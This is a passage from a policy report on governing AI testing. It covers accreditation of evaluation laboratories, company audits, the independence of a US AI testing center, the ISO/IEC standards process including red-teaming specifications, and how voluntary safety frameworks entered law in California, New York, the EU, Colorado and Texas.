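6. **Renewal.** NVLAP renews accreditation every year and normally visits every two years after the first renewal. It can suspend a laboratory whose work deteriorates.

A common formula for the fifth step divides the difference between a laboratory's result and the reference value by their combined uncertainty:

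E = (x − X) / √(U² + V²)

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and U and V are their 95 per cent margins. The laboratory passes if E is between −1 and 1. In the AI institutes' first joint exercise, Singapore's original score was 6.5 points below the American one. If both margins were half a point, E was about −9, so Singapore would have clearly failed and looked for the mistake it later found.

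In the same exercise, the British score was still 1.6 points below the American one after the corrections, which gives an E of about −2.3. The UK would therefore fail if the American score were the reference, but pass easily if its own were. A laboratory that measures lead in water can check itself against a sample with a known amount of lead. No AI model has a known score, so the organiser has to either use the average score of expert laboratories as the reference or specify the settings so closely that every laboratory should get the same result.

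### Accrediting testers before the tests are settled

ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory use its own method, without waiting for a formal standard, if it shows that the method suits the purpose. An agency could therefore start accrediting AI testers now. This would be worthwhile because many of the mistakes in AI testing, such as missing records, broken tasks and unknown model versions, are ordinary failures that accreditation catches in other fields.

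Readers may think an accreditation certificate shows that a test is sound, when it only shows that the laboratory can run the test properly. Accreditation could have shown that a laboratory ran Perspective API, the discredited toxicity scorer, exactly as its maker intended, but the scores would have been no better. NVLAP's programme for encryption laboratories avoids this problem because a detailed federal standard, FIPS 140, sets the requirements each product must meet. In AI safety, the agency would be vouching for laboratories while people still disagreed about the tests.

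There may also be too few laboratories for comparison tests, which work best with many participants. Only a few evaluators get early access to the leading models. If accreditation became a condition of access, the first evaluators accredited could keep newcomers out.

An agency should begin with the requirements that apply to any test: secure handling of models, complete records, independence from the developer, and correct statistics. It can add individual tests to the scope as it finishes checking them, starting with automated benchmarks, which are the easiest to repeat. Each certificate should state in plain language that it covers how the laboratory ran the test, not whether a model that passed is safe.

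### Auditing the company as well as the model

A laboratory that tests only the model cannot tell whether the company ignored the results. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, who founded the audit non-profit AVERI, and his colleagues propose wider audits that would use non-public information to examine a company's systems and its safety and security practices. The paper's four AI Assurance Levels measure how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the company is.

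At the first level, auditors have limited time and access and must trust much of what the company tells them, as outside testers do today. The second level requires deeper access to the company's internal information. The fourth is continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, and it could support a treaty between rival states. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The third and fourth levels depend on methods that nobody has fully developed.

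This scale would help with voluntary agreements such as the Joint Commitment, which does not specify how thorough its independent audits must be. An agency could ask each company to state the level of its audits. But the scale does not define adequate protection, so an auditor with complete access still has to decide what counts. If the only standard is the company's own framework, a weak framework will make the audit easy to pass.

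The Federation of American Scientists, a policy non-profit, has proposed a clearinghouse for evaluations, a central place that collects methods and results so that others can find and compare them. It could cost far less than a programme of official tests, and it would spare an agency much of the work of searching system cards for missing settings. But if developers could choose which results to share, they would mostly share favourable ones. An agency that runs a clearinghouse should therefore ask developers to register each test before they start it, as medical researchers register trials, so that others can see when a result hasn't been published.

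Developers support outside assessment on their own terms. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI described three kinds: independent tests, reviews of its own methods, and probing by specialists. It offers to pay the assessors and says that payment never depends on the result. It also reviews what they want to publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Some review is reasonable, because a report might reveal a way around the safeguards. But a company that chooses the assessors, pays them and approves the text can influence what the public learns in three ways, even if it never asks for a different result. An agency could remove the first two by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the assessors itself.

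### Access, staff and money

Government testers face some of the same pressures. CAISSI depends on voluntary agreements for early access to models, so a developer that disliked a report could refuse to cooperate the next time. Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards, and internal records to learn whether the company's own tests missed something. An official report should state what access the testers had, because "we found no dangerous capability" means little if they saw only refusals.

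An institute's budget limits how many models it can test and how many specialists it can keep. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the center in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice its current allocation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on the number of technical experts, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. OpenAI has also asked policymakers for more support for the center, which is helpful, but an institute's budget should not depend on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

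### CAISSI's independence from the White House

On 12 October 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier. A White House official said the reason for the move was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment. The informal reporting arrangement that two former officials described in November is consistent with this account but does not confirm that anyone had moved.

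One argument for the change is that CAISSI takes part in the government's testing of models before release, and its warnings are of little use if they reach decision-makers too late. ABC News reports that some people expect the center to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. The center would benefit from steadier leadership. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

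Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. The White House could influence the results without anyone falsifying a score, by choosing which models to test, when to publish, and which reports to hold back. Some of CAISI's aims also conflict with neutral measurement. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas, including supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad and tracking competition with China. Reports that favoured American models over Chinese ones would make it easier to support that adoption.

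The NIST division that runs AITE has more protection, because it tests whatever owners submit and has promised to post every result. CAISSI examines foreign models with or without their makers' consent. Security work requires this, but it lets officials choose the targets. A foreign agency that uses CAISSI's results should therefore give more weight to those that another institute has reproduced, such as joint assessments with the UK.

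Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge. By August members of Congress were asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also refused to release key documents about its unpublished testing framework, despite a September agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project. The silence could be due to security, lack of staff, political pressure or something else, and outsiders cannot tell which.

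Official statistics offer a partial remedy. American statistical agencies announce in advance when they will publish figures such as the unemployment rate, so that politicians cannot quietly delay bad news. An AI institute could likewise register each assessment when it begins, set a date for a public summary, and state who saw the draft and what changes they requested. It could keep dangerous details in a confidential annex. Such rules do not protect staff from being fired. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, but the bureau had published the figures on schedule, and everyone could see what had happened.

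## Taking a practice to a formal standards body

A government can rewrite its agency's guidance or stop its official tests at any time. It has much less power over an international standard, because national bodies from dozens of countries approve the text and vote on later changes. This protection and the broad agreement behind an approved text are both reasons to take a good practice to a formal body. But in AI testing the process has been slow, and the documents have so far left out many of the details a tester needs.

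### From proposal to publication

SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO and IEC share, writes most of their AI standards. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) lists 49 national bodies that take part and vote (P-members) and 26 that mainly observe (O-members). The subcommittee had published 40 documents by September 2025 and was working on another 61.

A full standard goes through six stages. ISO numbers them, so an outsider can see how far a project has got.

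| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Proposal | A national body or partner organisation proposes a project | The committee's P-members vote, and at least five must offer experts |
| 20 Preparation | A working group writes a draft | The working group's experts |
| 30 Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | The committee, by consensus |
| 40 Enquiry | National bodies vote and send comments | All national bodies, not only the committee's members |
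| 50 Approval | National bodies vote on the final draft | All national bodies |
| 60 Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | |

In both of the later votes, at least 75 per cent of the national bodies voting must approve the draft (ISO, 2026). If 40 bodies vote yes or no, 11 objections are enough to block it.

Countries can also object much earlier. In October 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 called for a twelve-week ballot on whether to develop a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application. The committee did so over objections from Germany and the United Kingdom, with Australia and Brazil abstaining.

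Each country has one vote, however large its AI industry. Its national body gathers local experts, who agree on the country's comments and votes. BSI posts new proposals online and invites comments from the public. An agency that is not the national body can send staff to these meetings, nominate experts to the international working group or offer to edit a draft. NIST, for example, edits SC 42's planned data format for reporting AI incidents. The UK is well placed on testing because both leaders of the joint working group on the subject come from BSI.

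Large companies can gain influence despite the rule of one vote per country. Several interviewees in Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* described multinational companies that place experts on several national committees at once. Agreement among ten countries may therefore be less independent than it looks.

ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 chose 36 months for an amendment that adds generative AI to its standard vocabulary. The committee set a publication date of 26 October 2026, almost four years after the release of ChatGPT.

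ISO and IEC also have quicker routes, each with a drawback. A technical specification needs only a two-thirds vote of the committee's P-members and skips the wider enquiry. Committees use one when experts do not yet agree enough for a full standard. A technical report is even easier to approve, but it contains only information, so nobody can comply with it. Under the fast-track procedure, an existing standard goes straight to the enquiry vote, which leaves other countries little chance to shape it. An outside organisation can write its own text and submit it for approval as a publicly available specification. Roberts and Ziosi warn that fast-tracking and outside submissions bring less rigorous scrutiny, which could let companies capture the process. They add that both routes are still slow compared with the pace of AI development.

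### NIST's Zero Drafts

NIST has no vote in SC 42, but it can draft a text before the formal process begins. In March 2025 it started the AI Standards Zero Drafts project to speed up the writing of standards and hear from people who never attend committee meetings. NIST chooses a topic with public input, releases an outline, writes a draft and revises it after further comments. It then submits the revised draft to a standards body as a proposal. People can take part by sending an email or hosting a listening session.

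One of the two documents in the pilot project, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), lists the facts that a developer should or could make public about a model or dataset. NIST released this draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. A standard based on it might fill some of the gaps that make system cards hard to compare.

The other document, on testing, was still an outline when NIST updated the project's page on 30 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline for comments. NIST's *Outline* (2025) uses "evaluation" as the general term and "testing" for evaluation that measures something by a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. For example, a hospital chatbot might pass verification by correctly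 answering 95 per cent of a set of questions, as the contract requires, but fail validation because the contract left out the languages that patients speak.

NIST does not plan to prescribe test methods in the standard, so it is unlikely to include an approved virology test, for example. NIST thinks the methods are changing too fast. The main text would instead help organisations work out what they need to know and which kind of evaluation they could use to find out. An appendix would describe current methods.

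NIST will also lose control of the text. It plans to send the draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would then have to propose it to SC 42, which would have to accept it. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor, and it does not plan to maintain the document.

The project has not yet shown that it saves time. Neither draft had reached a standards body by the end of July 2026, almost 17 months after the project started. If NIST submitted the testing draft in early 2027 and SC 42 took 24 months, the standard would appear in 2029. A good first draft may shorten the committee's work, but for now wider participation is the better reason for the project.

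Two other NIST drafts on testing are easy to confuse with this one. NIST wrote both as guidance, not as proposals for a standards body. AI 800-2 is the guide to benchmarks, and AI 200-2 describes the "TEVV-Athlon", a four-stage method for building a custom assessment. The public could comment on AI 200-2 until 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

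### How red-teaming entered the ISO/IEC 42119 series

Developers describe red-teaming in their system cards, and AI institutes also practise it, but no formal standard specifies how to do it. SC 42 and the software-testing committee are now covering it in ISO/IEC 42119, their series on testing AI. The table shows the latest stage on record for four parts of the series.

| Part | Subject | Stage |
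|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation | Final draft in February 2026 |
| 7 | Red-teaming of all types of AI system | Project registered in April 2025 |
| 8 | Systems that answer text prompts with text | Project began in September 2025; a working group has prepared a draft |

All four are technical specifications, not full international standards. Part 2 applies ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series on software testing, to AI. Testers are to choose their methods according to a system's risks. The vote on Part 2's final draft ran from 9 June to 4 August 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO sells the published version for 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025), whereas many common AI tests are free.

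*ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's national standards body (ISS), describes Part 7 as general guidance on planning, running and reporting a red-teaming exercise. Part 8 shows more clearly how a common practice changes as it enters the formal standards system, because its proposal names the practices it is based on.

Singapore proposed part 8. Its technology regulator, IMDA, and its enterprise agency, EnterpriseSG, announced this in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), at the start of an SC 42 meeting they hosted in April. The project had already started on 12 September 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, an entry on the website of DIN, Germany's national standards body. IMDA and EnterpriseSG present the standard as a continuation of Singapore's own work, including a toolkit called AI Verify and a starter kit for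 testing applications built on language models.

BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* contains the text of the proposal and was open to public comment. The proposers argued that test methods were fragmented and that developers were asking for consistency. They cited the AI institutes' joint exercises of November 2024 and February 2025, a red-teaming guide from Japan's AI institute, and two free testing tools, the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

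The proposal keeps red-teaming as a key method and, like the AI institutes, combines it with benchmarks. But it narrows red-teaming to attacks through prompts, leaving out others such as poisoning a model's training data. The proposers chose this scope because, they say, governments and companies mostly red-team through prompts. The proposal also covers only text and treats safety as one part of a system's quality.

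The proposers also decided against setting specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. This could weaken the standard considerably. Suppose one laboratory sends a chatbot 10 independent prompts and another sends 3,000, and neither finds a failure. The first can rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent, while the second can rule out rates above about 0.1 per cent. If the final text kept to the proposal, both laboratories might be able to claim they followed the standard.

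As with NIST's benchmark guide, the committee could leave the number open but require every report to state it. There is still time to ask for this. ISO lists the project at stage 20, and a timetable of 18 to 36 months would put publication between March 2027 and September 2028. An agency that wants the change should propose it to its national body now, with suggested wording.

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that makes AI benchmarks, contributes to SC 42's technical work. It reports that parts 2 and 3 cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. It says both parts have been published, but ISS's *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3.2* still listed part 3 as a draft in February 2026. MLCommons is now helping with part 8, drawing on its experience with a safety benchmark called AILuminate.

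An example in a standard is not a requirement, so a company can follow part 2 without running an MLCommons benchmark. This is sensible, because a committee would struggle to replace a compulsory benchmark each time advances in models made it outdated. Being named still gives the benchmark some authority, which benefits MLCommons. An agency on the committee should ask what evidence supports each benchmark before agreeing to name it, even as an example.

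### The European committee and its missed deadline

SC 42 can drop a subject if its members cannot agree. JTC 21, the European committee, has less freedom because it is writing standards to support a law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Companies that follow the finished standards will be presumed to conform to the parts of the AI Act that the standards cover.

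JTC 21 missed the Commission's deadline of 30 April 2025. Almost seven months later, it was due to meet in Copenhagen to continue its work, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

The delay arose partly because CEN and CENELEC could adopt only some ISO/IEC standards directly. Roberts and Ziosi note that others were judged inadequate for the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, helps an organisation manage its own use of AI, while the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard on quality management. The committee also had to cover all ten subjects at once, mostly with volunteers, and reach consensus in areas with little settled practice.

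In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Small groups of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its enquiry vote could be published without a second vote. These measures save months, but they give most committee members less say over the text and remove the last chance to reject it. The last quarter of 2026 is nearly over, so anyone planning around that date should check the status of each standard separately.

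In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's main duties, partly because the standards were not ready. A legislature that relies on a committee in this way gives the committee considerable influence over when the law takes effect, even if none of its members want a delay.

Britain's BSI is a member of CEN and CENELEC and can send experts, but under EU law only national bodies from the EU and the wider European Economic Area decide whether to adopt a standard the Commission has requested. A British agency with a good test method may therefore do better to propose it to SC 42, whose standards JTC 21 can then adopt.

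### Settled questions and new ones

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including writers and users of standards and people at rival institutions. They focused on one case, standards for fairness in language models, which they did not choose to represent all AI standards. Their findings therefore apply less directly to tests for biological or cyber risk.

The interviewees respected the formal bodies' procedures but doubted that many organisations used the resulting standards. Organisations were using ISO/IEC 42001 but not most other AI standards, partly because companies already faced similar documents from industry groups and AI institutes. Some interviewees also questioned whether an international committee could settle a matter of values. For example, one interviewee said that a standard based on a common American hiring rule would be illegal to apply in the UK. The rule treats a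 hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's.

Participation was uneven too. One interviewee said that well-paid experts working for large technology companies spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. OpenAI and several other leading developers were largely absent. Efforts to include more people also slowed the work, because new members reopened questions that the others had almost settled.

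Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should concentrate on general procedures, management and "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well. AI institutes and industry groups should write the detailed test methods, which need frequent changes. They do not want these newer institutions to replace ISO, as younger organisations did for internet standards. Internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work together, but an AI developer's product works even if its safety tests differ from everyone else's. Formal bodies can use certification and their links to regulators to add the missing pressure for common tests.

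*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the institutes should have a larger role because they have technical experts, government backing and international contacts. It also compares three groups of countries that could write standards with the institutes' help.

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
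| Like-minded countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul countries | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A worldwide group like SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for explaining how models work |

These ratings are judgements, and SC 42's low mark for expertise is debatable, since the committee has more than 800 experts. The three groups could work in parallel. The international Network of AI institutes now most closely resembles the first group. Its July 2026 guidance shows that like-minded governments can agree on test methods, but it contains no safety thresholds, so the harder half of the proposal, agreeing on those thresholds, is untested. The institutes are less dependable partners than they seemed in 2024, because a change of government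 can alter an institute's priorities or stop it publishing.

Both proposals would have institutes and formal bodies work together. Roberts and Ziosi found the existing ties weak, but Singapore's proposal for part 8, which refers to the institutes' exercises, is a sign that they can improve. The main disagreement is about thresholds. A small group of governments could set one quickly, but countries outside the group would have no say in how much danger is acceptable. An agency can avoid much of this dispute by taking only the method, not the threshold, to a standards body.

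For example, a formal standard could require every report of a capability test to disclose its main settings. The Network could publish a numbered procedure for running the Virology Capabilities Test and update it every few months. SecureBio and other specialists would write the test's questions and keep them secret. SC 42 would not have to vote each time someone replaced a question, and the formal standard would still be useful if the virology test no longer was.

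### Measuring whether a standard did any good

Publishing a standard shows only that a committee finished its work. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026, NIST GCR 26-069) proposes a way to find out what happened after publication. The proposal is meant for discussion, and Lane notes that nobody had applied the approach to AI standards.

Her method starts with a theory of change, an explanation of how the standard is supposed to lead to its goal. For part 8 of the testing series, the theory might be that experts draft and publish the document, laboratories adopt it, and their reports become more complete. Buyers and regulators would then notice weak systems sooner, and fewer people would come to harm. If the harm does not fall, the agency can look for the step that failed.

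Adoption is hard to observe. Lane suggests counting purchases, downloads and citations; surveying likely users; and checking whether published reports match the standard. Checking reports is the most informative, because a laboratory can buy a standard and ignore it.

The agency also needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. One way to get it is difference in differences, which compares changes in two groups, such as ten laboratories that adopt part 8 and ten that do not.

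| Reports that state the number of prompts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories that adopted the standard | 30% | 70% | +40 points |
| Other laboratories | 25% | 45% | +20 points |

The laboratories that used the standard improved by 40 points, and the others improved by 20 points without it. The standard's estimated effect is therefore 40 − 20 = 20 points, rather than the 40 points a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

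This estimate assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the standard. That may be false, because careful laboratories are more likely to adopt a standard and might have improved faster anyway. The agency can check for this in reports from earlier years. If the adopters were already improving faster, 20 points is too high. The estimate could be too low if the other laboratories copied the adopters' reports.

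More complete reports are only a step towards the goal, so the agency could also give both groups the same model to test, before and after publication, and see whether the adopters' results move closer together. Lane recommends collecting data before a standard takes effect, which for part 8 means starting while the committee is still drafting. She also advises using an outside evaluator with no stake in the result, and doing a feasibility study first because there may be too few adopters for a sound comparison.

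Effects on safety may take years to appear. Lane notes that the most common wait for a return on agricultural research was 11 to 20 years, though she thinks AI's pace could bring results sooner. In the meantime, the agency can ask laboratories that ignored the standard why they did so, as it would with its own guidance. If they found the standard too complex, the committee can simplify it at the next revision. If models had changed too much by the time the standard appeared, the agency should have kept the subject in guidance, which it could have updated within months.

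## Tracing how voluntary standards enter regulation

A practice can become a legal duty without passing through a standards committee. In September 2025 California ordered the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, two years after Anthropic published the first one voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn such practices into law, though most of the practices remained voluntary. A standards agency needs to know how this happens, because legislators may attach penalties to its guidance or to a test it would have advised against.

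### Six routes into law

| Route | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Names a standard or test that people must meet | Virginia's police may use face recognition software only if it reached 98 per cent accuracy on a relevant NIST test |
| Presumption of conformity | Assumes that anyone who follows a named standard complies with the law | EU authorities presume that a toy built to the EN 71 standards meets the safety rules those standards cover |
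| Safe harbour | Shields organisations that followed a standard from some liability | An Ohio company whose security programme follows a NIST framework has a defence if customers sue after a data breach |
| Duty to publish a framework | Makes companies write, publish and follow their own rules | California's SB 53 |
| Code of practice | Accepts adherence to a code as proof of compliance | The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
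| Government purchasing | Buys only from suppliers that meet a standard | The US Department of Defense makes suppliers that hold sensitive unclassified information follow NIST SP 800-171 |

The routes differ mainly in what happens to someone who ignores the standard. Police in Virginia would break the law by using software that had not passed the required test. A toy maker that ignores EN 71 can still sell in the EU once an approved body has examined its toys. An Ohio company without a NIST-based programme breaks no law but lacks a legal defence. SB 53 is unusual because each company writes the rules it must follow.

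Legislators also have to choose whether a law cites a dated version of a standard or whichever version is latest. Citing the latest version keeps the law current, but it lets an agency change people's legal position by editing a document. Ohio softened the effect by giving companies a year to adapt to each revision.

### Safety frameworks in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues pointed out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) that no other jurisdiction could then compel such evaluations, and that no standards existed for them. The European Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to fill the gap. Developers that sign and follow the Code can use it to show compliance until a European standard is ready. Other developers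 must show compliance another way.

The Code adopted the basic design of the voluntary frameworks. As Stelling and colleagues note, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. It must define tiers of risk, describe safeguards and security, and assign responsibilities. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies had promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The Code likewise requires signatories to decide in advance how much risk they would accept, and to proceed with a model only if the risk is acceptable.

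The Code also added requirements that few of the voluntary frameworks included. All signatories must assess the same four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also send the AI Office a report on each model, bring in independent evaluators unless an exception applies, and report serious incidents.

Independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. Some of its wording on tests resembles researchers' proposals. Paskov and colleagues had wanted evaluations to have four qualities: internal validity (the result is true of the test setting), external validity (it holds outside that setting), reproducibility, and portability between organisations. The Code uses the first three terms. Although developers helped to write the Code,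 Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### California's SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond existing practice. It would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, quotes his veto message, which pointed to guidance the US AI Safety Institute was developing. Officials can therefore cite an agency's unfinished guidance as a reason to delay a law, as well as draw on it for a law's text.

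The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) became law on 29 September 2025. It includes a finding that the major developers had already established frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The law requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of model weights and risks from the company's internal use of its models. Most of the ten match elements that METR had found in the voluntary frameworks.

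Most of the voluntary frameworks set conditions for halting deployment or development, but SB 53 does not require developers to stop. A developer only has to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model.

The legislature added several duties towards the state and the public. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They must also publish their reasons for any material change to their framework within 30 days of making it. This duty addresses the silent revisions that Zhu counted, but the law does not require developers to mark what changed in the text, so a company might be able to comply with a vague explanation.

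The definition of catastrophic risk also settles whether developers can count other models when judging how much risk their own adds, a question on which the voluntary frameworks had disagreed. It excludes risk from information available in a similar form elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that a rival's model gives the same help. The baseline still changes as more information becomes public, but unlike Meta's, it does not change with each new model release.

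Other provisions disappeared or shrank before the final vote, according to the Assembly committee.

| Earlier version of SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Penalties of up to $10 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Strictest duties for developers with revenue above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| The attorney general could adjust which developers the law covers | A state department advises the legislature |
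| Public disclosure of risks from internal use | Confidential summaries |
| Protection for contractors who report dangers | Protection for employees only |

For the smallest company in the top group, the maximum penalty fell from the equivalent of 10 per cent of annual revenue in the earlier version to 0.2 per cent in the final law.

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Anthropic supported it, writing that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed. The company also argued that, without a law, competition could push developers to cut back on safety. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups wanted further changes. They objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and noted that small companies can build dangerous models too. *California's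 AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

The final law lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. That will depend largely on the framework's wording. A company that wrote only that it "may" pause cannot break that promise, so SB 53 could give developers a reason to weaken their promises. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons, and the timing alone doesn't show that the law was the cause.

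### New York's RAISE Act

New York started with a stricter bill but ended up with almost the same law. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) describes opposing pressure from the technology industry and the bill's sponsors.

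Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a version that used much of the Californian text and kept some of the original provisions (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). She signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

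New York clearly copied California's text. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's finding about industry best practice nearly word for word and covers the same ten subjects in the same order. It also includes California's remark about AI's benefits for "wildfire forecasting and prevention."

New York's changes mostly concern enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must file a statement about their ownership and contacts. They must also share the cost of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can make further rules. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois has since passed a law on the same themes,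 and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework in Colorado and Texas

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to give it a large role in a general AI law. The Colorado AI Act covered "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Organisations that used these systems would have needed a risk management programme, and the law named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as standards for judging whether the programme was reasonable. An organisation that found and fixed its own violation could also use its compliance with either one as part of its defence.

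Those duties never took effect. Colorado first postponed them to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes a much narrower law about transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The new law drops the duty to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*), and it removes the broad system of risk management that gave NIST's framework its purpose in the 2024 act. It is due to apply from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*).

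Before the repeal, Polis had urged legislators for two years to revise the law, and the US Justice Department had challenged one of its provisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the original law and its replacement, told CBS News (2026) that the first one was "pretty aggressive" and that he might have been ahead of his time.

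Texas gives NIST's work a smaller role that still has legal force. An early draft of its AI law, from December 2024, resembled Colorado's and used NIST's framework as a guide to companies' duties. The version that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026, dropped most of those duties and mainly bans certain intentional misuses of AI. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the framework, or with another recognised framework.

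NIST's profile describes 12 risks and more than 200 actions that organisations might take. NIST expects organisations to choose the actions that suit their circumstances, and did not write the profile as a test of legal compliance. A company that took 120 of the actions and had good reasons to skip the rest would have used the profile as NIST intended, but a Texas court would still have to decide whether that was substantial compliance. NIST could help by explaining how organisations should record their choices. It should also remember that any edit to the profile may now change a defendant's position in Texas.

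### Chinese requirements for generative AI

China comes closest to putting a particular safety test into regulation. Its interim rules on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require providers of services offered to the public that could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The rules include little detail on how to assess a model. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published those details in a technical document, TC260-003.

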